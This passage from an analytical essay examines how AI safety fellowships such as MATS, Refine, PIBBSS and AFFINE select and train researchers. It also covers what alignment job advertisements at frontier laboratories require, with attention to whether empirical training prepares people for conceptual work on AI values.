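| Stipend | $15,000 | $5,000 a month | $19,200 |
| Computing budget | $12,000 | $8,000 a month | $24,000 |

Fellows also get housing and meals. The computing budget was smaller than the stipend in the summer call but is larger than the stipend in the two later calls. A larger computing budget helps people who train models but makes little difference to people who write definitions.

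After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, for a total of up to 15 months, and about 75% continue. MATS bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of two milestones (MATS, 2026). In past cohorts these were a research plan and a poster presented at a closing symposium. Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who found she could make no progress on a hard problem, could have written a good plan. But twelve weeks later her poster would have had to explain why she was stuck, and she would have needed a mentor who valued that.

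### Who decides which projects exist

MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which advisers help to choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It paid special attention to specialists' ratings of applicants in neglected areas.

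A fellow can therefore work on what AI should value only if a suitable researcher wants to supervise that work and the advisers rate that researcher well. In 2024 the programme had an "agency" track, which covered agent foundations, value learning and cooperation between AI systems. The seven tracks in the latest call are empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, founding and field-building, and biosecurity. Agent foundations still has a stream, but no track is named after values.

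For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected the mentors' projects and streams publicly listed by MATS and three similar programmes, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had been applying to such programmes, mostly without success, and came to think of each project as a bet on what new researchers should work on. Counting listings can show a shortage of supervisors for questions about values, but not how many applicants would like to work on them. A stream for one fellow also counts as much as a stream for eight, unless the listings are weighted by the number of places.

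### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed account of how MATS selects people is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It lists no author or publisher, but it almost certainly came from someone working for MATS, because it uses anonymised application records from five cohorts and mentors' ratings from four of them, and recommends changes to the next round.

The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the writer describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, while the table has it falling from 44% to 35%. The tables are the safer guide. The figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

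| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage, where mentors review applications | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Another 63 people went on a waiting list. The figure of about 600 that MATS often gives for the last stage counts only the empirical track, which had exactly 638 people at that stage.

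A language model did much of the early sorting, first removing applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then grading the rest against a rubric. The grading removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that empirical applicants in the bottom three-fifths by score almost never reached a mentor, while nearly everyone in the top fifth did.

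### Scoring a philosopher and an engineer

For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades as follows:

Score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Two invented applicants, graded from 0 to 10, show the effect:

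| | Philosopher | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 9 | 5 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 6 |
| Soft skills | 8 | 6 |
| Technical execution | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| **Score** | **4.7** | **6.3** |

The philosopher's score is 0.50 × 0.60 × 9 + 0.35 × 2.3 + 0.15 × 8 = 4.7. Without the relevance discount, the philosopher would score 6.5 and finish slightly ahead, despite being almost unable to program. Studying more mathematics would hardly help, because raising that grade from 6 to a perfect 10 adds less than 0.3 to the total.

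A low score is reasonable if the job is to run experiments on language models, but the formula may not be good at picking experimenters either. MATS chose the weights by judgement. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* used data on 480 empirical applicants in the last stage to work out which weights would best predict whom mentors ranked. The weight on machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero, and the weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23%. With those weights the philosopher scores 5.2 and the engineer 5.9, so the gap shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.7.

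The new weights predict only slightly better than the official ones. Given one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the official score places the ranked applicant higher about 67% of the time and the fitted score 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. All 480 applicants had passed the earlier screens, so the fit can't show how mentors would have judged the people they never saw.

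Mentors in different research areas also look for different skills. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics, followed by relevant research skills, while mentors in AI control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. A single score for all mentors is therefore a compromise between their preferences, even within empirical research.

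### A measure that predicts admission but not performance

MATS has used a CodeSignal coding test in selection, which is quick and gives every applicant a comparable score. Over three cohorts, MATS found that these scores predicted admission fairly well but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the admitted researchers' work. The analyst who examined the scores recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

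Part of this result may be a statistical effect of rating only the people who got in, most of whom had presumably done well on the test. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professionals are best. Still, the rest of the application did not predict performance very well either. In three cohorts, everything MATS knew from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings.

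Mentors graded fellows on four aspects of their work, but the four grades mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression. The ratings are therefore a crude measure of particular strengths. A fellow with excellent philosophical judgement who is slow at coding might get mediocre grades on all four.

There is a little evidence that watching people work reveals strengths that a score does not capture. Neel Nanda selects his fellows through a separate process. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the central score, but mentors still ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's process, compared with under 9% of all applicants. The sample is tiny, and these trainees had a chance to impress him that others lacked. Still, a trial is a plausible way to judge conceptual researchers, whose strengths may not show in engineering grades.

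A written proposal can also help someone with a weak test score get an interview. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by an applicant to the autumn cohort who had no machine-learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, apparently near the bottom. They wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, and eight rejected them. The ninth, the OpenAI safety team's stream, invited them to an interview, and they thought this was mainly because of their essay. It accepted them after a presentation that they felt had gone very well. The essay described which models they would run, which evaluations they would use, and how intermediate results would change their plans. A philosopher could write an equally good proposal but might find it much harder to name a result that would change the plan.

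References may add to an outsider's difficulties. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than having any other type of referee, but someone who has spent five years in an ethics department usually has ethicists as referees. Having an AI safety referee predicted later performance only modestly, and most of that information was already in other parts of the application.

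### Separate tracks for theory and policy

Applicants who don't want to run experiments can choose other tracks, and many do. Theory was the second most popular in summer 2026.

| Track | Applied | Last stage | Ranked | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
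| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |

These figures count everyone who ticked a track at the start, and people could tick several, so the last column adds up to 186 although MATS made only 126 offers. Of the 126 successful applicants, 107 had ticked the empirical track and 19 had not, so at least 17 of the 36 who had ticked theory must have ticked both. Some of them may have joined empirical streams, so fewer than 36 people may have got places to do theory. The autumn applicant had also ticked both, and considered this typical of people interested in technical work.

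MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a different rubric, used for the policy and governance tracks. It replaced technical execution with "analytical communication" and judged relevance to policy and to technical work separately. This rubric would suit the invented philosopher much better. Research skills were again the best single predictor of whom mentors ranked. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low grades for research skills, however well those applicants wrote.

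The tracks also had a writing test, which 82 people completed. Its scores predicted mentors' choices barely better than chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Judging analytical writing is close to what funders of conceptual research have to do. If a programme with thousands of applicants can't yet do it reliably with a standard test, a philosopher has good reason to prefer a specialist's judgement.

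MATS does not seem to have published a comparable formula for theory. In the winter 2027 call, only empirical applicants take central tests of coding and research taste. Applicants to the other tracks who pass the general application, which includes a 20-minute reasoning test, apply directly to streams. Mentors judge their answers, and some ask for a longer research proposal. Conceptual researchers therefore face one less obstacle, but their chances depend more on which mentors the programme has.

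A theorist's criteria can be very different, as in Abram Demski's summer stream. Demski, who lost his job when MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team in 2024, offered to supervise research on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He described a good fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Suppose the philosopher scores 9 for philosophy, the engineer scores 3, and both score 6 for mathematics. The products are 54 and 18, so the philosopher is a much better fit. Because the skills are multiplied, strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Demski would consider someone with almost no mathematics, but expected them to have trouble producing or checking proofs. Someone with no philosophical skill might not see which theorems were worth proving.

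Demski planned a weekly one-hour meeting with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting, and aimed to settle on a topic by the second week. The "megastream", a group of empirical mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, follows almost the same timetable. Its fellows hear dozens of researchers pitch projects, spend about a week trying some out, and start on one in the second week. Many of these projects lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A week is often enough to find out whether an experiment can run, but much less often enough to find out whether a question about trust makes sense.

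### What alumni do afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Sixty-eight percent of those who replied had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

The response rate implies there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be working in alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from their old programme.

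Of those who shared details of their job applications, 49% said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning credentials that an employer can easily recognise. Both effects help a researcher get hired, but only the first supports the claim that the programme builds skills.

A 2025 survey asked about this more directly. MATS received 123 replies and analysed 106 of them. It counted these explanations for the programme's effect on people's careers:

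| What helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills are the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. The accompanying text concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skills less often, but this is true only if the CV, connections and reference answers are added together, for a total of 75 mentions. Some alumni may have given several of these answers, so the 75 mentions may come from fewer than 75 people. Alumni seem to credit the programme both with real training and with making them easier for an employer to judge.

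The survey's figures on employers are much less useful. Of 18 respondents from the most recent group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory. The two categories overlap, so the figures don't show what share of alumni went to each kind of employer. The text also gives a range of 50–80% or more for safety organisations, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%.

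Early in 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% had co-founded an organisation. By late November, it put the first figure at 75% for alumni who had attended before 2026, and counted more than 215 publications. These percentages combine people who test language models, prove theorems and write policy, so they don't show whether anyone moved to a harder question.

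A few answers to the 2024 survey bear on this. One respondent had joined MIRI's agent foundations team, which disappeared within months. Another had about ten projects in mind and planned to start with "the quicker, tractable ones". A third was trying to break neural networks down into understandable parts so that interpretability could properly begin, which would then make agent foundations research possible, and finally alignment. This last plan resembles the skill-building claim, except that knowledge of neural networks carries over rather than the researcher's own training. All three answers describe individual experiences or intentions, and the survey reported no later check on what the respondents did. Programmes aimed at conceptual researchers offer better evidence on whether such training prepares people for that work.

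### What would they have done without the programme?

Even an accurate retention rate would not measure the programme's effect. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and the selection process favours those with publications and references from the field. Many of them would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, says that its main purpose is to speed up careers rather than to convert people to the field. He describes many rejected applicants as very proficient and says that some have experience in safety research. He expects that, without the programme, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

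Nobody has published a comparison between fellows and similar applicants who missed out. Mentors preferred the people who got offers to those on the waiting list, so later differences between the two groups might reflect that preference. A lottery would avoid this problem. Suppose MATS had given its 126 summer places at random to the 189 people whom mentors had ranked. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the others worked in safety two years later, the programme would have added about 25 people to the field. Counting every fellow still working in safety would put the figure at 101. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 14 points either way, so a single cohort would give MATS some evidence of the programme's effect.

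In forum comments, Kidd has discussed randomising admissions and set out the arguments for it. The main drawback is that a lottery would turn away some of the applicants mentors most wanted. He has also warned that short-term measures may be highly misleading for AI safety, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships and lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions others could use it to answer.

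Testing the skill-building claim would require recording which question each applicant wanted to study before the programme and which one they were studying several years later. Retention alone would not test it, nor would a lottery that measured only employment. If fellows who arrived with questions about values dropped them more often than similar applicants who lost the lottery, that would support the structural-bias claim. The programme would be doing what its defenders hope if fellows who had started with experiments were more likely to take up questions about values than similar applicants who were not selected.

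## Programmes that tried to train conceptual researchers

A record of which researchers changed subject would not show whether their earlier training helped them. Someone who runs experiments for three years and then takes up a question about values may answer it better because of those years, or may just start three years later. The evidence on this is indirect, and comes from the skills that different kinds of project exercise and from a few programmes that tried to train conceptual researchers without first training them in experiments.

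### What an empirical project exercises

| Skill | Practice in a typical three-month empirical project |
|---|---|
| Running experiments | Almost daily |
| Writing clearly | Regular, mostly in the standard form of a paper or poster |
| Choosing problems | Some, usually among projects a mentor already thinks worthwhile |
| Noticing that a concept is confused | Occasional, when a result makes no sense |
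| Working for months without results | Very little, because mentors and funders expect results sooner |

Writing probably carries over best, and a philosopher could do without the first skill. The dispute is about the other three. MATS does try to teach people to choose problems, a skill it calls "taste", which includes knowing which assumptions to question and when to give up on an idea. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that scholars' ratings of their own understanding of the main alignment agendas rose by an average of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. Two scholars' ratings fell by a point. The staff suggested that these two had been inconsistent, or had overestimated themselves at the start. A scholar replied that their understanding might really have got worse, because MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely.

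The case for transfer begins with how quickly a real system can correct a mistaken theory. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant named Rohan describes an exercise with a metal ball and a curved toy-car track on a table. Trainees had to put a cup where the ball would land, ideally at the first attempt. Suppose the ball descends 30 cm on the track, leaves it horizontally and falls another 75 cm. If it slid without friction, it would land this far from the end of the track:

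2 × √(0.30 × 0.75) = 0.95 m

But a solid ball that rolls puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning, which shortens the distance from 0.95 m to 0.95 × √(5/7) = 0.80 m. A trainee who forgets the spin misses the cup by 15 cm and finds out in less than a second. Someone who tests an idea every two weeks gets 26 such corrections a year and could develop good judgement much faster than someone who spends the year on one question.

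However, these corrections are about answers, and the trainees already knew what counted as success. Szabo and Modgil have no such standard for their hospital robot, and most of their work is finding one. People used to two-week cycles may also learn to drop any question on which they make no progress in two weeks.

Delay may harm conceptual work more than experiments. According to *A note about differential technological development*, many people can observe current AI systems at the same time, but conceptual work tends to proceed in sequence. In the worst case, conceptual work might need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished framework. If a question takes one person six years of continuous thought, twelve people with six-month grants can't answer it in that person's place.

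*The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how researchers can fail by producing findings that are too concrete to generalise to much more capable AI in time, or too abstract to connect with practice in time. An apprenticeship in experiments protects well against the second failure but may make the first more likely.

### Advice for people without quick feedback

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of MIRI's logical induction paper, worked on the core problems of alignment for about a decade. In November 2025 he published *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* under the name tsvibt. He thinks newcomers to these problems will probably have to make sacrifices, because the most important problems are hard for outsiders to recognise and so attract less money, mentorship and collaboration.

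His main exercise needs no experiment. One person proposes a plan for building a useful and safe AI system, and then they or a partner look for the fundamental reason it can't work. He recommends doing this five or ten times as often as people otherwise would, and starting with complete plans, because a plan for one component can look sound just because it leaves the hard part to another. The Alignment Research Center judged its contest on latent knowledge in much the same way. The exercise gives feedback within hours, but the quality of that feedback depends on the skill of the person looking for the flaw.

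Benson-Tilsen is wary of newcomers who immediately ask "Alignment to what?". He considers the question important and unanswered, but thinks people often choose it because it challenges the easiest assumption to challenge, and so avoid learning what earlier researchers found. He adds that the field has hardly investigated what values are. In his view, studying values requires knowing the existing arguments well without accepting their assumptions, which is a different preparation from running experiments.

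A commenter pointed out that talent for this research is hard to recognise, perhaps even for the person who has it. Newcomers might therefore have to prove themselves in less abstract technical work first, which would put off experienced people from other disciplines, but the commenter asked whether such work was necessary training anyway. Benson-Tilsen called this a big problem and said he didn't know what to do about it. He had advised about ten people to take a job and spend five hours a week (about six full-time weeks a year) thinking about alignment from scratch, but he didn't know whether this had worked for anyone.

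It may have worked for him and for some others who later joined MIRI. In at least some of those cases, the job was unrelated to AI safety, such as ordinary software engineering or graduate school. He suspects that people who take a job in safety usually adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or free time for their own inquiry. He admits this is speculation, but if he is right, an unrelated job could be better preparation than a related one, which is nearly the opposite of the skill-building claim.

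He thinks the obvious way to test someone's ability is to pay them for one to four years of independent investigation. Ten people at $60,000 a year for two years would cost $1.2 million, less than 1% of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The newcomers would also be risking years of their time, since he expects most of them to make no progress.

In another exchange, a commenter who favours experiments told Benson-Tilsen that the most useful research usually starts when someone tries something extremely simple and gets a surprising result, and asked how he would check a theory against reality. Benson-Tilsen answered that he would look at minds and think about them. He said that only humans have minds at present and that introspection gives the best access to them. He would value surprising experimental results much more if he thought language models were minds. He accepted that working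 on simpler problems probably builds some of the knowledge, skills and tools for harder ones, but he wanted people to distinguish work on the hard parts from work that might lead to it.

The two of them disagree somewhat about training, but more about whether today's models resemble the systems that matter. If they do, a beginner who experiments on them is learning about the right subject. Otherwise, the beginner is in the position Benson-Tilsen describes with an analogy about ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. He compares most current alignment research to drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like grinding stones, a skill that could eventually produce telescopes. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which leads to calculus after a very long time. Even in his analogy, some practical skills turn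 out to be useful, though perhaps too late.

### Refine's five participants

Adam Shimi started Refine in 2022 because no other programme specifically trained people to create their own conceptual research agendas. He wanted more people with their own approaches, like Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. He gave the feedback himself, as a generalist, so that participants would not simply adopt a specialist's assumptions. Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted the programme, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it.

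Participants in the three-month programme spent two weeks discussing the history and philosophy of science and how people reason about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Of the five people Shimi selected, two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that, a few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi judged none of the five participants a success. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more skills before working on alignment directly.

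Together the five participants had published around 25 posts. *Refine* (Ruby, 2022) lists several, including one on treating AI safety as a technical engineering problem and one on tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones. Established researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the alignment problem by the end. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

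Shimi first blamed how he had selected participants. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, where he would not find linguists or sociologists. He also thought he should have required participants to want to do conceptual work immediately, tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. None of the four traits requires experience with experiments, although frequent experiments give people practice in being wrong.

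Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. If each had a one-in-five chance of meeting Shimi's target, all five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), compared with about 3% of the time if each had an even chance. The result therefore suggests that Refine's method doesn't usually work, but the method could still occasionally produce a researcher with a new approach.

Shimi did not run a second cohort. He thought MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers, and that his own team's research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also begun to doubt the aim of creating new researchers, because it leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He wrote that this might be sensible if there is plenty of time, but he already had a plan to work on. The same objection applies to the claim that people should build their skills on easier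 questions first, since this also postpones the hard ones.

Nobody seems to have published a later account of all five participants. Linda Linsefors mentored at a theory seminar in 2026, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel took part in the debate over Wentworth's essay on the field's incentives.

### Six weeks of exercises with Wentworth

Wentworth trained people within MATS, where he could choose them by his own criteria. Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) announced in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that applicants for that summer's programme would answer questions specific to each mentor. The training that Rohan describes took place online later that year. Participants met four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour a day, or roughly 24 hours in total. Separate weeks covered experiments, writing, theory and strategy.

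In the experiment week, participants trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and measured how its error changed when they slightly altered its internal numbers. Two days later, they had to work out what they had actually measured. They also read abstracts of experimental papers and looked for ways the researchers might have measured something other than what they intended. Rohan found the main experiment very difficult and did not get far.

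Rohan enjoyed the theory week much more. Participants tried to define the "boundary" of an agent, such as an AI system, then looked for mistakes in one another's definitions and asked what would go wrong if people relied on them. On another day they had to turn such a concept into a conjecture and prove it. Wentworth wrote that he had run this session badly, because many participants made a concept precise but never claimed that anything followed from it.

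A conceptual idea can fail within an afternoon, but only once someone has made it precise enough to imply something. Suppose a group defines an AI system's boundary as the set of channels through which it can affect the world. From this definition, the group might conjecture that a system with one channel that carries ten yes-or-no signals can cause at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) different outcomes. The group can prove this if the outside world always responds to the same signals in the same way. But this limit doesn't make the system safe, because one of the outcomes could be a disaster, so the group learns that its concept leaves out something important.

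In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, which draws on feedback sessions with an earlier cohort, Wentworth describes two opposite mistakes. Some people never make their abstract ideas concrete, and others do it too early, using makeshift definitions. He thinks the best advice for most newcomers is to work on the field's most important problems, but he expects that those who don't already agree will have to learn this the hard way, as he did.

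Wentworth agreed with Rohan that many of the exercises had needed more time. By 2024 he was more pessimistic about training in general. He wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that he had tried training people to some extent and now thought nothing could replace years of technical study. His argument doesn't support an apprenticeship in AI experiments, because he doesn't think even a doctorate in machine learning gives people the general technical skill that a physics doctorate does.

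Rohan came away preferring theory and writing to experiments, but was unsure how much time to spend learning before starting research. Another of Wentworth's trainees, Thomas Larsen, told MATS that the programme had more than tripled how fast he learned. Before that, he had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked the mathematics, and had no view of his own on which parts of alignment mattered. Larsen worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter, and continued his research at MIRI. He then left to found the Center for AI Policy, and later joined the AI Futures Project as a researcher. The training seems to have improved his choice of problems, but he did not stay in theoretical research.

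### PIBBSS and borrowed expertise

If conceptual research takes years of preparation, a programme can look for people who already have that preparation from another field. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has paired such people with alignment mentors for about three months since 2022. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

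In the first year, 121 people applied and 20 got places, including about five philosophers and a similar number of physicists and researchers on complex systems. Six fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk. The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research, but that too little of it reached readers during the programme. They partly blamed academic incentives, which encouraged fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker.

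The first cohort offers some direct evidence on how expertise transfers. Projects on agent foundations, complex systems and the nature of minds progressed most consistently, with about half gaining momentum. Fellows could work on these using the vocabulary of their own disciplines. Projects that applied ideas from biology or physics to current machine learning were harder, and those that went well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. This supports a limited version of the skill-building claim. Experience with AI systems helps with conceptual questions about those systems, but evidently isn't needed for every conceptual question.

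For the second cohort in 2023, the PIBBSS organisers required three reports from each of the 18 fellows, on their goals, plans and progress, and ended the programme with public talks. They thought the reports improved the amount and quality of "legible research output". In effect, they had brought some of the requirements of empirical programmes into a conceptual one. They were considerably more excited about the results than they had been with the first cohort, but it is hard to say how much the reports contributed, because the second cohort also had about three more years of research experience on average.

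Several of the 2023 projects were closely related to questions about values. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which agents work out a community's unwritten rules by watching who obeys and who breaks them. Gabriel Weil published a proposal for making AI developers legally liable for catastrophic risks. Erin Cooper examined what it would mean to be justified in trusting an AI system, but submitted no written work. Cooper's project was perhaps the most purely philosophical of the three, but one case is weak evidence about philosophical projects in general.

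In 2022 PIBBSS's organisers had more trouble attracting legal and political theorists than natural scientists, although political theorists have long asked whose interests should count. Fellows' work in 2023 still mostly concerned natural systems. The latest call, *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026), invites applications from ethicists, political theorists and people in the humanities. Applicants submit a personal statement and go through several interviews, in which they develop a project and find a mentor. About 20 fellows were to spend November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town and receive accommodation and $3,000 a month.

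The fellowship now has more than 73 alumni, and the call mentions positions at Anthropic, UK AISI, Google, Oxford and Harvard. It doesn't say how many work at each or what kind of research they do, so readers can't tell whether a philosopher who went to Anthropic still does philosophy. The organisation has also expanded in mathematics. It collaborated on a three-month fellowship in technical alignment, described in *Announcement*, and has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on mathematical foundations. Two years is a much fairer trial of slow research than three months, but a philosopher without mathematical training would have little chance of getting one of these posts.

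### A month with nothing to hand in

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026, removed the demand for results altogether.

| Programme | Length | Participants | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | Three months | 5 | Blog posts and a research idea |
| Wentworth's training, 2022 | Six weeks, part-time | – | Exercises, an explanation of a mathematical topic, a plan |
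| PIBBSS, 2022 | Three months | 20 | A research project |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | Three months | 18 | Three reports and a talk |
| AFFINE, 2026 | One month | 30 | None |

*AFFINE a retrospective* reports that participants doubted their output would go unjudged and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them directly to work on ambitious theory and not to attempt anything they could finish in a month. People from various backgrounds arrived with the habit of seeking quick results, which suggests that an apprenticeship in experiments isn't its only source.

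Participants taught one another, using an app to find someone who could explain a topic, while mentors gave talks and individual advice. A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The organisers warned against reading much into such numbers. Their real aim was for people to think freely about the whole problem, which they couldn't measure, and a month is too short to practise working for a long time without results. They are planning a fellowship to support longer periods of thought.

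### Who has switched

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers move from experiments to conceptual work or research on values, or in the other direction. The few known cases go in both directions. Richard Ngo, formerly at two laboratories, now favours agent foundations and was a mentor at AFFINE. He is an uncertain example, because working at a laboratory is not the same as training on experiments. Eleni Angelou, a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, is a clearer example on a smaller scale. She tested how easily people can steer language models with prompts, which led to a paper on the difficulties of studying such models' behaviour at all. Her experiments seem to have helped her find a conceptual question, as the skill-building claim predicts, though the question was about method, not values.

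Sam Marks moved from a theoretical contest to practical alignment research at Anthropic. Larsen left theory for policy, and several people at AFFINE already worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to. The published accounts of these programmes include no clear example of someone who trained on alignment experiments and then made a career of studying what AI systems should value.

MATS could fairly easily survey its alumni to measure how often they move from experiments to conceptual work. If 250 replied and 8% had made that move, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Even a rough figure would be better evidence than a handful of careers.

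## What frontier laboratories hire for

Researchers who finish a training programme often apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic offers $350,000–500,000 a year for its main alignment research post. These companies also give staff large amounts of computing power and access to their newest models. Their hiring requirements therefore influence what newcomers study long before they apply.

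### Five advertisements from 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind advertised at least five technical alignment posts between May and November 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for experimental work on the risks of future systems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* is for making models follow human intent, and its *Researcher, Alignment Science* is for training them to follow instructions and report their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, which closed by late August, was for work on supervising AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) covers several alignment teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also advertised their posts in London with much the same requirements, so the table counts each post once. A dash means the company did not ask for the skill.

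| Post | Coding | Experiments | Publications | Conceptual judgement | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Significant engineering experience; all interviews in Python | Some experience of empirical AI research | An advantage | – | – |
| OpenAI, Alignment | Strong engineering skills | PhD or equivalent research experience | – | Turning an ambiguous question into an experiment and deciding what the evidence supports | – |
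| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Excellent Python | Hands-on work with large models | – | Turning ambiguous questions into measurable experiments | – |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | Strong engineering skills | Hands-on work with large models | – | Intuition for which experiments will teach something | – |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Three years of software or machine-learning work | Safety research and training large models preferred | – | – | – |

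Papers matter less in these advertisements than students might expect. Only Anthropic mentions past papers, and it lists them as an advantage, not a requirement, though two of OpenAI's posts list producing publishable research as a duty. Papers count for more in senior posts. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* requires at least one scientific publication and six years of experience.

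OpenAI asks for conceptual judgement in all three of its posts, but always as a step towards an experiment. Someone who turned Szabo and Modgil's hospital dilemma into a test of which room a model sends the robot to would have the skill OpenAI wants, but a good argument about which room the robot should enter might not be enough.

OpenAI openly distinguishes the "intent alignment" that its Alignment Science team studies from its broader work on value alignment. The Alignment team concentrates on "risks that we can quantify", but OpenAI also wants it to develop model abilities that are "subjective, context-dependent, and hard to measure". The company is evidently willing to pay people to work on such abilities if they can find a way to measure them.

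The technical post closest to value-specification research is a research-engineering job, advertised in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, which describes training models to show "better moral reasoning, improved honesty, and good character". Laboratories also employ a few philosophers and people who write the documents that state a model's values, but they recruit them separately.

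### Coding tests and moral dilemmas

Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* encourages applicants to put interesting independent research or a thoughtful blog post at the top of their CV, and says that about half of the company's technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience. A conceptual researcher could therefore get an interview because of an essay, but would then have to write code live in tools such as CodeSignal. Anthropic advises engineers to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews.

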